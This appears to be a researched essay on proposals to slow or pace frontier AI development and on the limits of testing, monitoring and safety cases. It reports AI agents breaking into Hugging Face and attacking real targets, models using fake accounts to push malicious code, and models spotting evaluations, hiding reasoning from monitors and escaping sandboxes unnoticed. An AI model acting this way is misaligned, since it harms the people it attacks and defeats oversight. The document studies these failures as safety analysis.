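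Engineers could help bring about a scientific consensus by solving technical problems, but public buy-in is a political condition. Under the statement's terms, even if every scientist considered a superintelligence safe, its development would still have to wait for public acceptance. The one-sentence statement doesn't say who would decide that a consensus existed, or how anyone would know beforehand that a training run was going to produce superintelligence. A working ban would need a threshold that inspectors could apply before a run started, probably set well short of superintelligence.

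The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave a fuller argument for stopping in *The Problem* (2025). It goes roughly as follows:

1. AI capability has no natural ceiling at the human level.
2. A superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, because long and difficult tasks require a system to keep working towards a result and get round obstacles.
3. The goals would very likely be wrong, because developers have no reliable way to give a model the aims they want.
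4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal, since it would compete with people for resources and have a reason to stop them from switching it off.
5. Governments can still prevent this, but only with an aggressive policy that delays superintelligence for as long as necessary.

The third step is the most disputed. Kutasov's experiments at Anthropic showed that training can improve a model's behaviour in situations it was not trained on, so developers have some influence over what it pursues. Lindsey judges that such training often generalizes poorly, which supports MIRI's view. But a reader can be less confident than MIRI and still want a delay. Someone who gave the first four steps probabilities of 90, 80, 30 and 50 per cent, each assuming that the earlier ones hold, would put the chance of disaster at about 11 per cent, a risk few people would accept when boarding a plane.

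### Thresholds

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. But they propose limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each step up. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same.

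Their reason for a limit would remain even if researchers solved alignment and could reliably give an AI the right goals, whereas MIRI's argument would then lose most of its force. In *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Faisal (2026) reports their warning that with a perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Suppose a loyal AI hands a finance minister a 10,000-page plan for the economy. The plan may be excellent, but if she can't follow the reasoning, she can only accept or reject it.

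The proposal suggests perplexity as a measure and ties the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin points out that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories complied, or what would happen if they didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the post, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a fair description of the limits, because a limit with no starting value doesn't forbid anything yet. But it is too harsh on the demand for safeguards, because a developer required to demonstrate them to an independent judge would have to stop if it couldn't.

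OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already argued for thresholds in September. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that early results on reasoning models persuaded him in mid-2023 that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. He now expects progress to continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do more and more of the work of building their successors. He also thinks the main way of monitoring these models, reading their written reasoning, is becoming less effective.

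He concludes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. According to IT Brief UK, he wants companies' own safety frameworks to become mandatory standards that auditors, government agencies or international organizations could enforce. Until then, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. *很不幸，我们造出了“异星心智”* (2026), a Chinese translation from 华侨网, includes an editors' note that he was giving a personal view and that OpenAI had not announced a halt.

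OpenAI was speeding up at the time. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports that the company had released GPT-6 Astra three days before the essay. On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI also announced that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day they worked themselves. This doesn't make Pachocki wrong, and it may help explain why he wants mandatory bars, since a developer can believe that everyone should slow down and still see no point in slowing down alone.

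A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 虎嗅网's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026, roughly "We can't let Silicon Valley's talk of braking on AI scare us"), finds two contradictions in the essay. The first is that Pachocki asks everyone to slow down, but his strongest reason for training smarter models is that people will need them as a defence against other AI. The commentary predicts that the arms race will happen and the slowdown won't. The second is that he would hand alignment to automated researchers, which means using one system that nobody understands to make sense of another. A shared threshold would partly resolve the first contradiction, because it would slow the attackers' AI as well as the defenders'. The second is harder to answer, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* raises a similar worry without assuming that the automated researchers are dishonest.

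### Pacing

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks AI progress has to slow, though he considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gives two reasons for reaching this view over the previous few months. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They did little damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

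The September essay proposes that every frontier developer admit outside evaluators, that companies and governments in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian states. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the domestic part into five principles for legislation:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and makes serious incidents public.
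2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organizations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with roughly the access of an employee check whether the company's safety practices are adequate and work as it describes.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could make the wait much longer.
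5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law blocks the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The fifth principle is a threshold, so Amodei's position overlaps with Altman's and Pachocki's. The waiting period is the more distinctive idea. It applies to what a company does with a model before the public sees it, which is when recursive self-improvement would happen.

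How much time would the wait gain? Suppose a new model makes research a times as fast as the old one did, and the company has to wait w days before using it. Researchers carry on with the old model in the meantime, so the wait slows their work without stopping it. They do w days of research at the old speed, which would have taken w/a days at the new speed, so

delay = w × (1 − 1/a)

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 75-day wait sets the company back 37.5 days. If it makes research only 25 per cent faster, the same wait sets the company back 15 days. The rule therefore delays the company most when a model is a big advance, which is also when evaluators most need time.

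Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from a much more detailed forecasting model. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that disputed Narayanan and Kapoor's view of misalignment. He assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. In the median forecast, the wait delays the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by only about three and a half to five months. These estimates are highly uncertain.

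Lifland supports the wait and would like a longer one. He is less keen on making capability depend on whether a model's safety has kept up, because the science of assessing risk is too immature to prevent disputes over each decision. He prefers to cap the compute that companies use for AI research, which officials can measure without agreeing on whether a model is safe. But a cap slows careful and careless research alike, and it doesn't reward a company for solving a safety problem.

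Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, likes that with pacing a government could speed up or slow down development depending on how well institutions were coping. But he complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice. He adds that pacing is easy to endorse, but that it is much harder to defend any one of the flawed mechanisms for doing it. The table compares how far the three kinds of proposal have progressed.

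| | What must happen before capability advances | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence Statement | Scientists agree that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and the public accepts it | Which training runs the ban would cover |
| Altman and Brockman | Developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards at each threshold | The first limit, the judge and the penalty |
| Amodei | Companies pass assessments and tests, wait before using a new model for research, and match capability with safety | How to compare gains in safety with gains in capability |

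### Why safety should come first

People have made most technologies safe by trial and error. Engineers studied the bridges that fell down in the 1870s and built better ones. This works only if someone survives to learn from the failure and can still correct it. If an AI took permanent control of vital systems or killed most people, we would not be able to try again.

Small risks of irreversible catastrophe add up. If each new generation of AI has a 2 per cent chance of causing one, the chance that at least one of ten generations will do so is about 18 per cent. A developer could correctly judge nine models in a row to be safe and still learn very little about the tenth.

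The usual reply is that small failures will come before large ones, and Amodei treats the Hugging Face break-in as one such warning. The incident changed his mind, which is evidence that people can learn from a near miss. But a near miss helps predict a disaster only if the same fault causes both. Carlsmith worries about an AI that behaves well until it could succeed at misbehaving, and such an AI could cause a disaster without any small failures first.

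Another argument is that whoever imposes a risk by building AI should have to show that the risk is acceptable, as drug companies must with new medicines. Since 1962, a company in the United States has had to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, rather than leaving patients to prove that it is harmful.

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose experts can say only that a new model has a 0.1 to 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The developer goes ahead if critics have to prove danger, because they can't rule out the 0.1 per cent figure, but waits if it has to prove safety itself, because it can't rule out the 10 per cent figure.

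There are good reasons to make the developer prove safety. It has the model, the training records and the staff who understand them, so it can investigate more easily than anyone else. It also collects the profits, while much of the harm would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. But the principle leaves open how much evidence is enough, and a standard that no developer can meet would amount to a ban. That may now be the case for superintelligence. William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, writes that systems smarter than their supervisors will predictably raise new problems of control, which nobody yet knows how to solve. If he is right, a strict standard would block superintelligence until the research improved.

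The third argument is about the order in which inventions arrive. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed slowing the development of dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangers of other technologies. He calls this differential technological development. Applied to AI, it means learning how to control a system before learning how to build it.

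Making capability wait for safety is different from slowing all AI research. Suppose that at present rates a dangerous capability will arrive in three years and the method for controlling it in five, which leaves two years of exposure. If a law halves the speed of all AI research, they arrive in six and ten years, and the exposure doubles to four. If the law halves only the speed of capability research, the control method arrives a year before the capability. The effect of a pause therefore depends heavily on which work it allows to continue. Anthropic's trial of a waiting period, for example, lets safety and security researchers use the new model straight away.

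Researchers can reorder inventions only if they have some choice about which to pursue. Pachocki says they do. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which he writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but gives priority to recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research. Mowshowitz sees a difficulty in this, because an AI that can do alignment research looks very similar to one that can improve itself. A developer who speeds up one may be speeding up the other. Bostrom's principle is easier to apply to work such as securing a model's parameters against theft, which does little to make the model more capable.

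### When waiting makes things worse

All three arguments assume that if one developer waits, the dangerous capability arrives later. That may be false when there are several developers. A simple example with invented figures shows why.

Suppose a leading developer is about to build a much more capable AI, with a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe. If it spends another year on safety first, the risk falls to 4 per cent. But there is a 30 per cent chance that a less careful rival takes the lead during that year, which would add 5 percentage points. The expected risk is then

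4% + 0.30 × 5% = 5.5%

The developer did a year of useful safety work, and the world ended up in more danger than if it had gone ahead. In general, if waiting reduces the risk by r, and a rival that takes the lead adds b, waiting helps only when the chance q of being overtaken satisfies

q < r / b

Here r is 1 point and b is 5 points, so waiting helps only if q is below 20 per cent. An agreement that kept rivals to the same schedule and cut q to 5 per cent would lower the total to 4.25 per cent.

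Published safety research can change this result without an agreement if the rival uses it. If that reduced b from 5 points to 2, the total would be 4.6 per cent and waiting would be worthwhile. Amodei relies partly on this effect, which he calls a "race to the top". But the rival must be willing to adopt the methods, and in the example the rival is the less careful developer. When rivals are close behind and won't copy the safety work, the case for waiting depends on an agreement that binds them.

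A longer wait can require a wider agreement. Suppose the 30 per cent chance of being overtaken combines a 20 per cent chance from a domestic rival and an independent 12.5 per cent chance from a foreign one. A national law that held back every domestic company would leave only the foreign rival, and the total risk would be about 4.6 per cent. A one-year wait would then make sense without a treaty. Now suppose the developers want to wait three years. This would reduce the risk from their own AI to 3 per cent but raise the chance of the foreign rival overtaking them to 60 per cent. The total risk would be 6 per cent, so waiting three years would be worse than not waiting unless the foreign rival waited too.

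Amodei and Lifland seem to disagree mainly about how long a slowdown would need to last. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore probably an international deal. Parekh reports that Amodei estimates American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A two-year wait would use up that lead, so Amodei's plan also needs either some cooperation from China or measures that slow it down. He proposes seeking that cooperation while keeping export controls on advanced chips.

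### What would researchers do with the time?

Amodei once opposed a slowdown for a practical reason. When people called for a pause in 2023, he asked, "what would you do with the extra time?" Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do cheat and break into computers, so researchers can study those faults directly.

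Nora Belrose made a similar objection in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a 2023 essay for the Effective Altruism Forum. In the comments, a critic took her to be saying that alignment research needs larger models, and replied that several people had already questioned this. The objection was stronger then than it is now. Researchers could still study current models during a pause, and these misbehave often enough that there is more to learn from them. The objection would become stronger again if the most dangerous faults appeared only in models more capable than any that exist. Researchers would then have to build such a model to study those faults, which is a reason to advance in small steps with time between them.

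Belrose also doubted that enough countries would join, and predicted that supporters would either pause with too small a coalition or give up the idea. The arithmetic above supports her concern about a small coalition, since a pause that leaves out a serious rival can increase the risk.

Some people fear that a pause would never end. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, replies that forever is a long time, and that people are unlikely to forget about a technology with such large benefits. She compares the fear to that of someone on fire who won't let the flames be put out in case they never get warm again. She also considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little. Her argument is persuasive if the danger is as near as she believes, but a reader who thinks the risk is far lower would reasonably worry more about a rule outlasting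 the reason for it.

### The lives that delay would cost

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about AI, every year of delay will lead to the deaths of people who would otherwise have lived.

The two sides of this can be put in the same unit. About 60 million people die each year, and about 8.2 billion are alive. Let s be the share of yearly deaths that advanced AI would prevent, and r the amount by which a year's delay reduces the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Counting only people alive now, delay saves more lives than it costs when

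r × 8.2 billion > s × 60 million

If r is 1 percentage point, the left side is 82 million, which is more than the right side even if AI would have prevented every death in the world from the day it arrived. With r at 0.1 percentage points, the left side is 8.2 million, and delay causes more deaths than it prevents if AI would have prevented more than about 14 per cent of deaths. Counting future generations strengthens the case for delay, because extinction would prevent them from existing.

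But r can be negative, meaning that delay raises the risk. In the example where the developer waited alone, the risk rose by half a percentage point, which adds 41 million expected deaths to those caused by the delay in cures. The humanitarian case for delay therefore depends on the same agreement as the safety case.

A selective delay might also lead to fewer deaths than a general one. The Superintelligence Statement would not stop anyone from building a narrower system to design drugs. Mowshowitz says he would like AI to be worse at improving itself and better at mathematics, or preferably medical research, but that competition pushes developers the other way.

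### If other countries carry on

Amodei rejects a pause mainly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland would still begin with a pause, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's leaders were determined to race regardless, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

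Much depends on how people in China see the offer. The commentary in 虎嗅网 argues that a slowdown would be unequal, because a country that slows down while it is behind will never catch up. It describes international coordination, outside audits and compulsory standards as ways for the leading companies to secure their position in law, and recommends that China keep its own pace and treat alignment as a capability to develop. This is one commentary and not a government statement, but its complaint about unequal terms would be reasonable in a negotiation. A rule that froze everyone at their present level would preserve the American lead, whereas a common ceiling would let China keep advancing until it reached the same limit. Amodei's plan calls for cooperation but keeps the chip controls, so Chinese officials could easily see it as a way to preserve the American lead.

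### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his "AI czar", has called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules in its own interest. In September he also asked why the companies needed the government at all. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he told them they didn't need permission to slow down. He told CBS News that the fear of AI "is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Sacks would rely on product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product does, instead of a system of approvals.

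Opponents of regulation aren't alone in this suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom, but doesn't want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and was preparing to go public. A company in first place has an interest in rules that make it harder to overtake.

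Rules most often favour large companies by imposing costs that small ones can't afford. Amodei's rules would avoid the crudest form of this by exempting companies well behind the frontier, although they would begin to apply to a challenger just as it became a threat. The motive behind a rule is also poor evidence of whether the rule is good, and a better test is who controls it. Sacks and Karpf would have a strong case if companies chose the thresholds and paid the evaluators, but a weaker one if an independent agency set the limits and could refuse the leading company's own model.

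Sacks is right that any company may slow down by itself, but the developer in the example raised the risk from 5 to 5.5 per cent by doing so. To get the benefit, it needed its rivals to slow down too, and Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

Liability works well for harm that a company can afford to pay for. If an AI did $10 trillion of damage and its developer was worth $1 trillion, the developer could pay at most a tenth of the cost, so it would have too little reason to prevent the accident. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to the amount insurers could cover. Courts can also award damages only after the harm has happened, so liability would not help with a catastrophe that left nobody able to sue.

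## Can testing show that an AI system is safe?

Lawsuits come after the harm, so preventing a catastrophe requires evidence beforehand about whether a system is safe. Developers get most of this evidence from evaluations, in which they run a model on many tasks and count how often it misbehaves. A low count is more reassuring when there are more tests and they more closely match real use.

### What a clean record is worth

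Suppose a model fails with probability p each time somebody uses it, and testers run n independent tests without seeing a failure. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any failure rate that would give them a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is then

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. After a thousand tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and even that rate would mean a thousand failures a day in a product used a billion times a day.

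If the testers see one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. The developer will usually fix the fault, but the repaired model is a new model, so strictly speaking the count starts again from zero. Developers don't leave much time for long counts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's published assessment of that model, came out on 1 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed ten weeks later. (Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and only approved organizations can use it.)

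Tests also have to be independent to count in full. A program can turn 20 scenarios into 1,000 tests by rewording each one 50 times. If the model reacts similarly to every rewording, the testers have in effect run about 20 tests, and the limit is closer to 3/20, or 15 per cent.

### When real use differs from the tests

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are a fair sample of what the model will meet in use. Let w be the share of real uses that are unlike any of the tests. The tests give no information about those, so the limit on the overall failure rate becomes

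(1 − w) × 3/n + w

If w is 1 per cent, the limit stays above 1 per cent however many tests the developer runs.

The setting can change a failure rate greatly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found the break-ins it disclosed in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search identified three incidents, or one for every 47,000 transcripts. Someone who read a thousand of those transcripts at random would have had about a 2 per cent chance of finding an incident.

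Britain's AISI found a far higher rate in its own test that month. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs (21 per cent), the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 per cent. The tasks and some of the models differed, so the exact ratio between the two rates means little, but no single failure rate for Claude would have been even roughly right in both settings.

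Testers also have to notice the failures. Anthropic's July search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have internet access. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Applying the 3/n rule to that total would overstate the evidence for safety, because only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed any sign of internet access, and the other 472 million provide very little evidence about what Claude does when it has a connection.

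### People who search for failures

Attackers don't use a model at random. They keep trying until something works, and then they can share it. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 attacks and all of them fail, which leaves room for a success rate of about one in 1,000. An attacker who makes 3,000 attempts at that rate will succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

So the same number of attempts that gave the developer a respectable test result would almost certainly be enough to break the model.

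For misuse, the time or money an attack takes is a better measure than a failure rate. A British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general-purpose jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Every system they tested still had some weakness they could exploit. A figure like this covers only attackers who are no more skilled or persistent than the testers. If a team finds nothing in 100 hours, that is poor evidence about what a criminal group could find in 10,000.

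### When the model suspects a test

An AI model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, unlike a bridge, which carries the same load whether or not an inspector is watching. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models were telling tests apart from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

By December the evidence was much stronger. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes what the institute learned from testing new models before their release. ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, reports that in 96 per cent of runs in one such test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

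The 3/n rule could set the limit on a model's failure rate far too low if the model behaves well because it suspects a test. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no misbehaviour, but in 960 of them the model considers that it may be in a test. In the worst case, it behaved well in those 960 only because of that suspicion. Only the other 40 tests then show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, so the limit is 3/40, or 7.5 per cent, instead of 3/1,000, or 0.3 per cent.

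The worst case is probably too pessimistic, because a model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic has tried to measure how often awareness of a test affects what a model does. cheema (2026) explains the method in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, goes through the transcripts of an automated audit, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. If 43 per cent of the 1,000 clean tests were uninformative, 570 would remain and the limit would be about 0.5 per cent, not much worse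 than before.

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, either in direction or in size. This is a serious omission, because a model that flags a test and then acts as it would have acted anyway does the evaluation no damage. A model that suspects tests just as often in ordinary use would also do little damage, since its test results would still carry over.

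Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reconstructed the AISI incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and they advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. That seems right, since the people in the original incident were real and the model's mistaken belief did not protect them.

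Later models have behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether this is because of better training or because the models recognise that they are being tested. Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by suppressing the internal activity linked to suspicion of being tested and rerunning the same scenarios. If misbehaviour stayed rare, training would be the better explanation.

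### Watching the model at work

If tests can't rule out rare failures in advance, a developer can watch the model in use and step in. Usually a second AI reads what the first one does and raises an alarm. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of its tasks and the monitor catches a share c of those cases. The rate of misbehaviour that gets through is

p × (1 − c)

A monitor that catches 99 per cent of an AI system's failures cuts the rate of uncaught failures a hundredfold. Demonstrating that lower rate by testing the system without a monitor would take a hundred times as many tests as demonstrating the original rate.

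How high c can go depends on the model's monitorability. According to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), monitors can use a system's actions, its outputs and other evidence. The most useful other evidence has been the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), researchers from several organizations, including Bengio, described reading this text for signs of bad intent as a promising but imperfect safety method that might not last. *Monitoring Monitorability* later found that monitors that read the reasoning did better than those that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

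Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the model has to write down what matters. AISI tested this with mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing any working. It rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. The best earlier model could solve problems that would take the student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve ones that would take about 40. A model that can reason this much without writing it down could also plan some misbehaviour that wouldn't appear in its written reasoning.

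AISI then told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models were better at this than older ones, although they had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The experiment shows what models can do when instructed, but AISI gives no figure for how often they leave content out in ordinary use.

In another experiment, AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a model can reach. A monitor could see the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. For a still newer model, known only by AISI's code name Derwent, the rate was 32 per cent.

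The 45 per cent figure excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused. The model refused in 64 per cent of all runs, even though it was running without its safeguards. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16 per cent of the runs there ended in an unnoticed escape. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions. AISI concludes that monitoring remains useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

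### Why models are becoming harder to monitor

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues looked for the causes by tracking two proxies for monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it writes. Unwritten reasoning improved as the base model (the model after pretraining) got better at predicting text, and with some changes to the network's architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

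OpenAI describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases. Its leaders have also suggested basing limits on AI on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity consistently do more reasoning without writing it down. A limit on how low perplexity may go would therefore also restrain the skill that makes models hard to monitor, which counts in its favour. But each time developers loosened the limit, they would probably lose some of their ability to check the next model.

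Expectations about how well AI systems can be monitored have changed quickly. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that reasoning models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought, which it called good news, and that more post-training made them worse at it. By November its researchers had found that some kinds of post-training can make models better at it. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), an AISI study based on 25 interviews with experts, had warned in May that oversight was likely to get harder. In December Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some properties that monitors rely on had weakened faster than the researchers had expected.

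OpenAI's own assessment of GPT-6 Astra recorded a decline in monitorability compared with earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes it and argues that the company has no promising backup plan, since it doesn't yet use other techniques that look inside the model, although it is investing more in alternatives. The post also predicts that reading the reasoning will probably never be easier than it is now. That may prove too pessimistic. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of post-training that rewards a model when its reasoning R is informative about its answer A. They measure this by mutual information:

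I(R; A) = Σ p(r, a) log₂ [ p(r, a) / (p(r) p(a)) ]

The sum runs over the possible pieces of reasoning r and answers a. Suppose half of a model's answers are safe and half unsafe. If the reasoning always reveals whether the answer will be safe, it carries one bit of information about the answer's safety, and if it gives no clue, it carries none. The method doesn't train the model against a monitor, which could teach the model to fool that monitor. Bakker and Anwar tried the method on three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less revealing, and monitorability improved in all three. This is good evidence that the decline isn't inevitable, but they haven't yet shown that the method works on a frontier model that has learned to do much of its reasoning unseen.

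### How a safety case fits together

No single test or monitor can show that an AI system is safe, so engineers combine their evidence in a safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, use a standard form that consists of a claim about what is safe, evidence for that claim, and an argument for why the evidence is enough. Engineers start with one overall claim and divide it into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly. They also write down their assumptions so that a reviewer can look for reasons an assumption might be false.

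Suppose a developer wants to use a new model to write code inside the company. The developer's overall claim might be that three months of this use has less than a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe. The sketch below loosely follows the eight-claim argument in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do much in secret | Tests of unwritten reasoning and of evading a monitor | The model did its best in the tests |
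| The faults people know about would do little harm | Audits and records of past incidents | The model's work resembles the tests |
| The model has no serious hidden fault | Experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, audits | A fault would have shown itself |
| Safeguards would stop a catastrophe if it did | Staged attacks on the monitors and security | Real attempts are as easy to catch as staged ones |
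| The list of dangers is complete | Review by experts | Nobody has overlooked an important one |

The third step is the weakest because it goes from "we found no hidden fault" to "there is none". If the model can recognize an audit, it would produce the same clean result whether or not it had a hidden fault. Anthropic says that a severe hidden fault affecting the model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely", but it rates two of the four supporting arguments as showing only that such a fault is "somewhat unlikely". It also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

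The third and fourth claims can also fail together. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could show that by flying, since the three billion hours needed would take one aircraft more than 300,000 years. Engineers rely on combinations of components instead. If three flight computers each fail independently once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

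An AI developer might try the same arithmetic. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a hidden fault and a 1 per cent chance that the safeguards miss it, the total risk is one in 10,000, as the overall claim requires. But a fault that survived the audits may have survived because the model is good at avoiding detection. If the safeguards would miss half of such cases, the risk is

1% × 50% = 0.5%

or one in 200. Anthropic doesn't make this mistake. It judges that its safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known faults, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from a hidden fault that affects everything the model does.

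### Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2

In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misalignment causes a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", because the summer's incidents had made the company less certain. It kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November. According to cheema, Anthropic's own investigations found that Mythos 5.2 was more aware of its situation than the company's other recent models, and Anthropic acknowledges that a model's awareness that it is being tested affects the company's confidence in the model's safety.

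When AISI had Mythos 5.2 try to escape from the weakest sandbox, the model's attempts went unnoticed more often than those of earlier models. A model that is good at escaping is safe only if it rarely tries, so Mythos 5.2's "low" rating depends more on its inclinations than a less capable model's rating would. Evaluation awareness makes those inclinations hard to measure.

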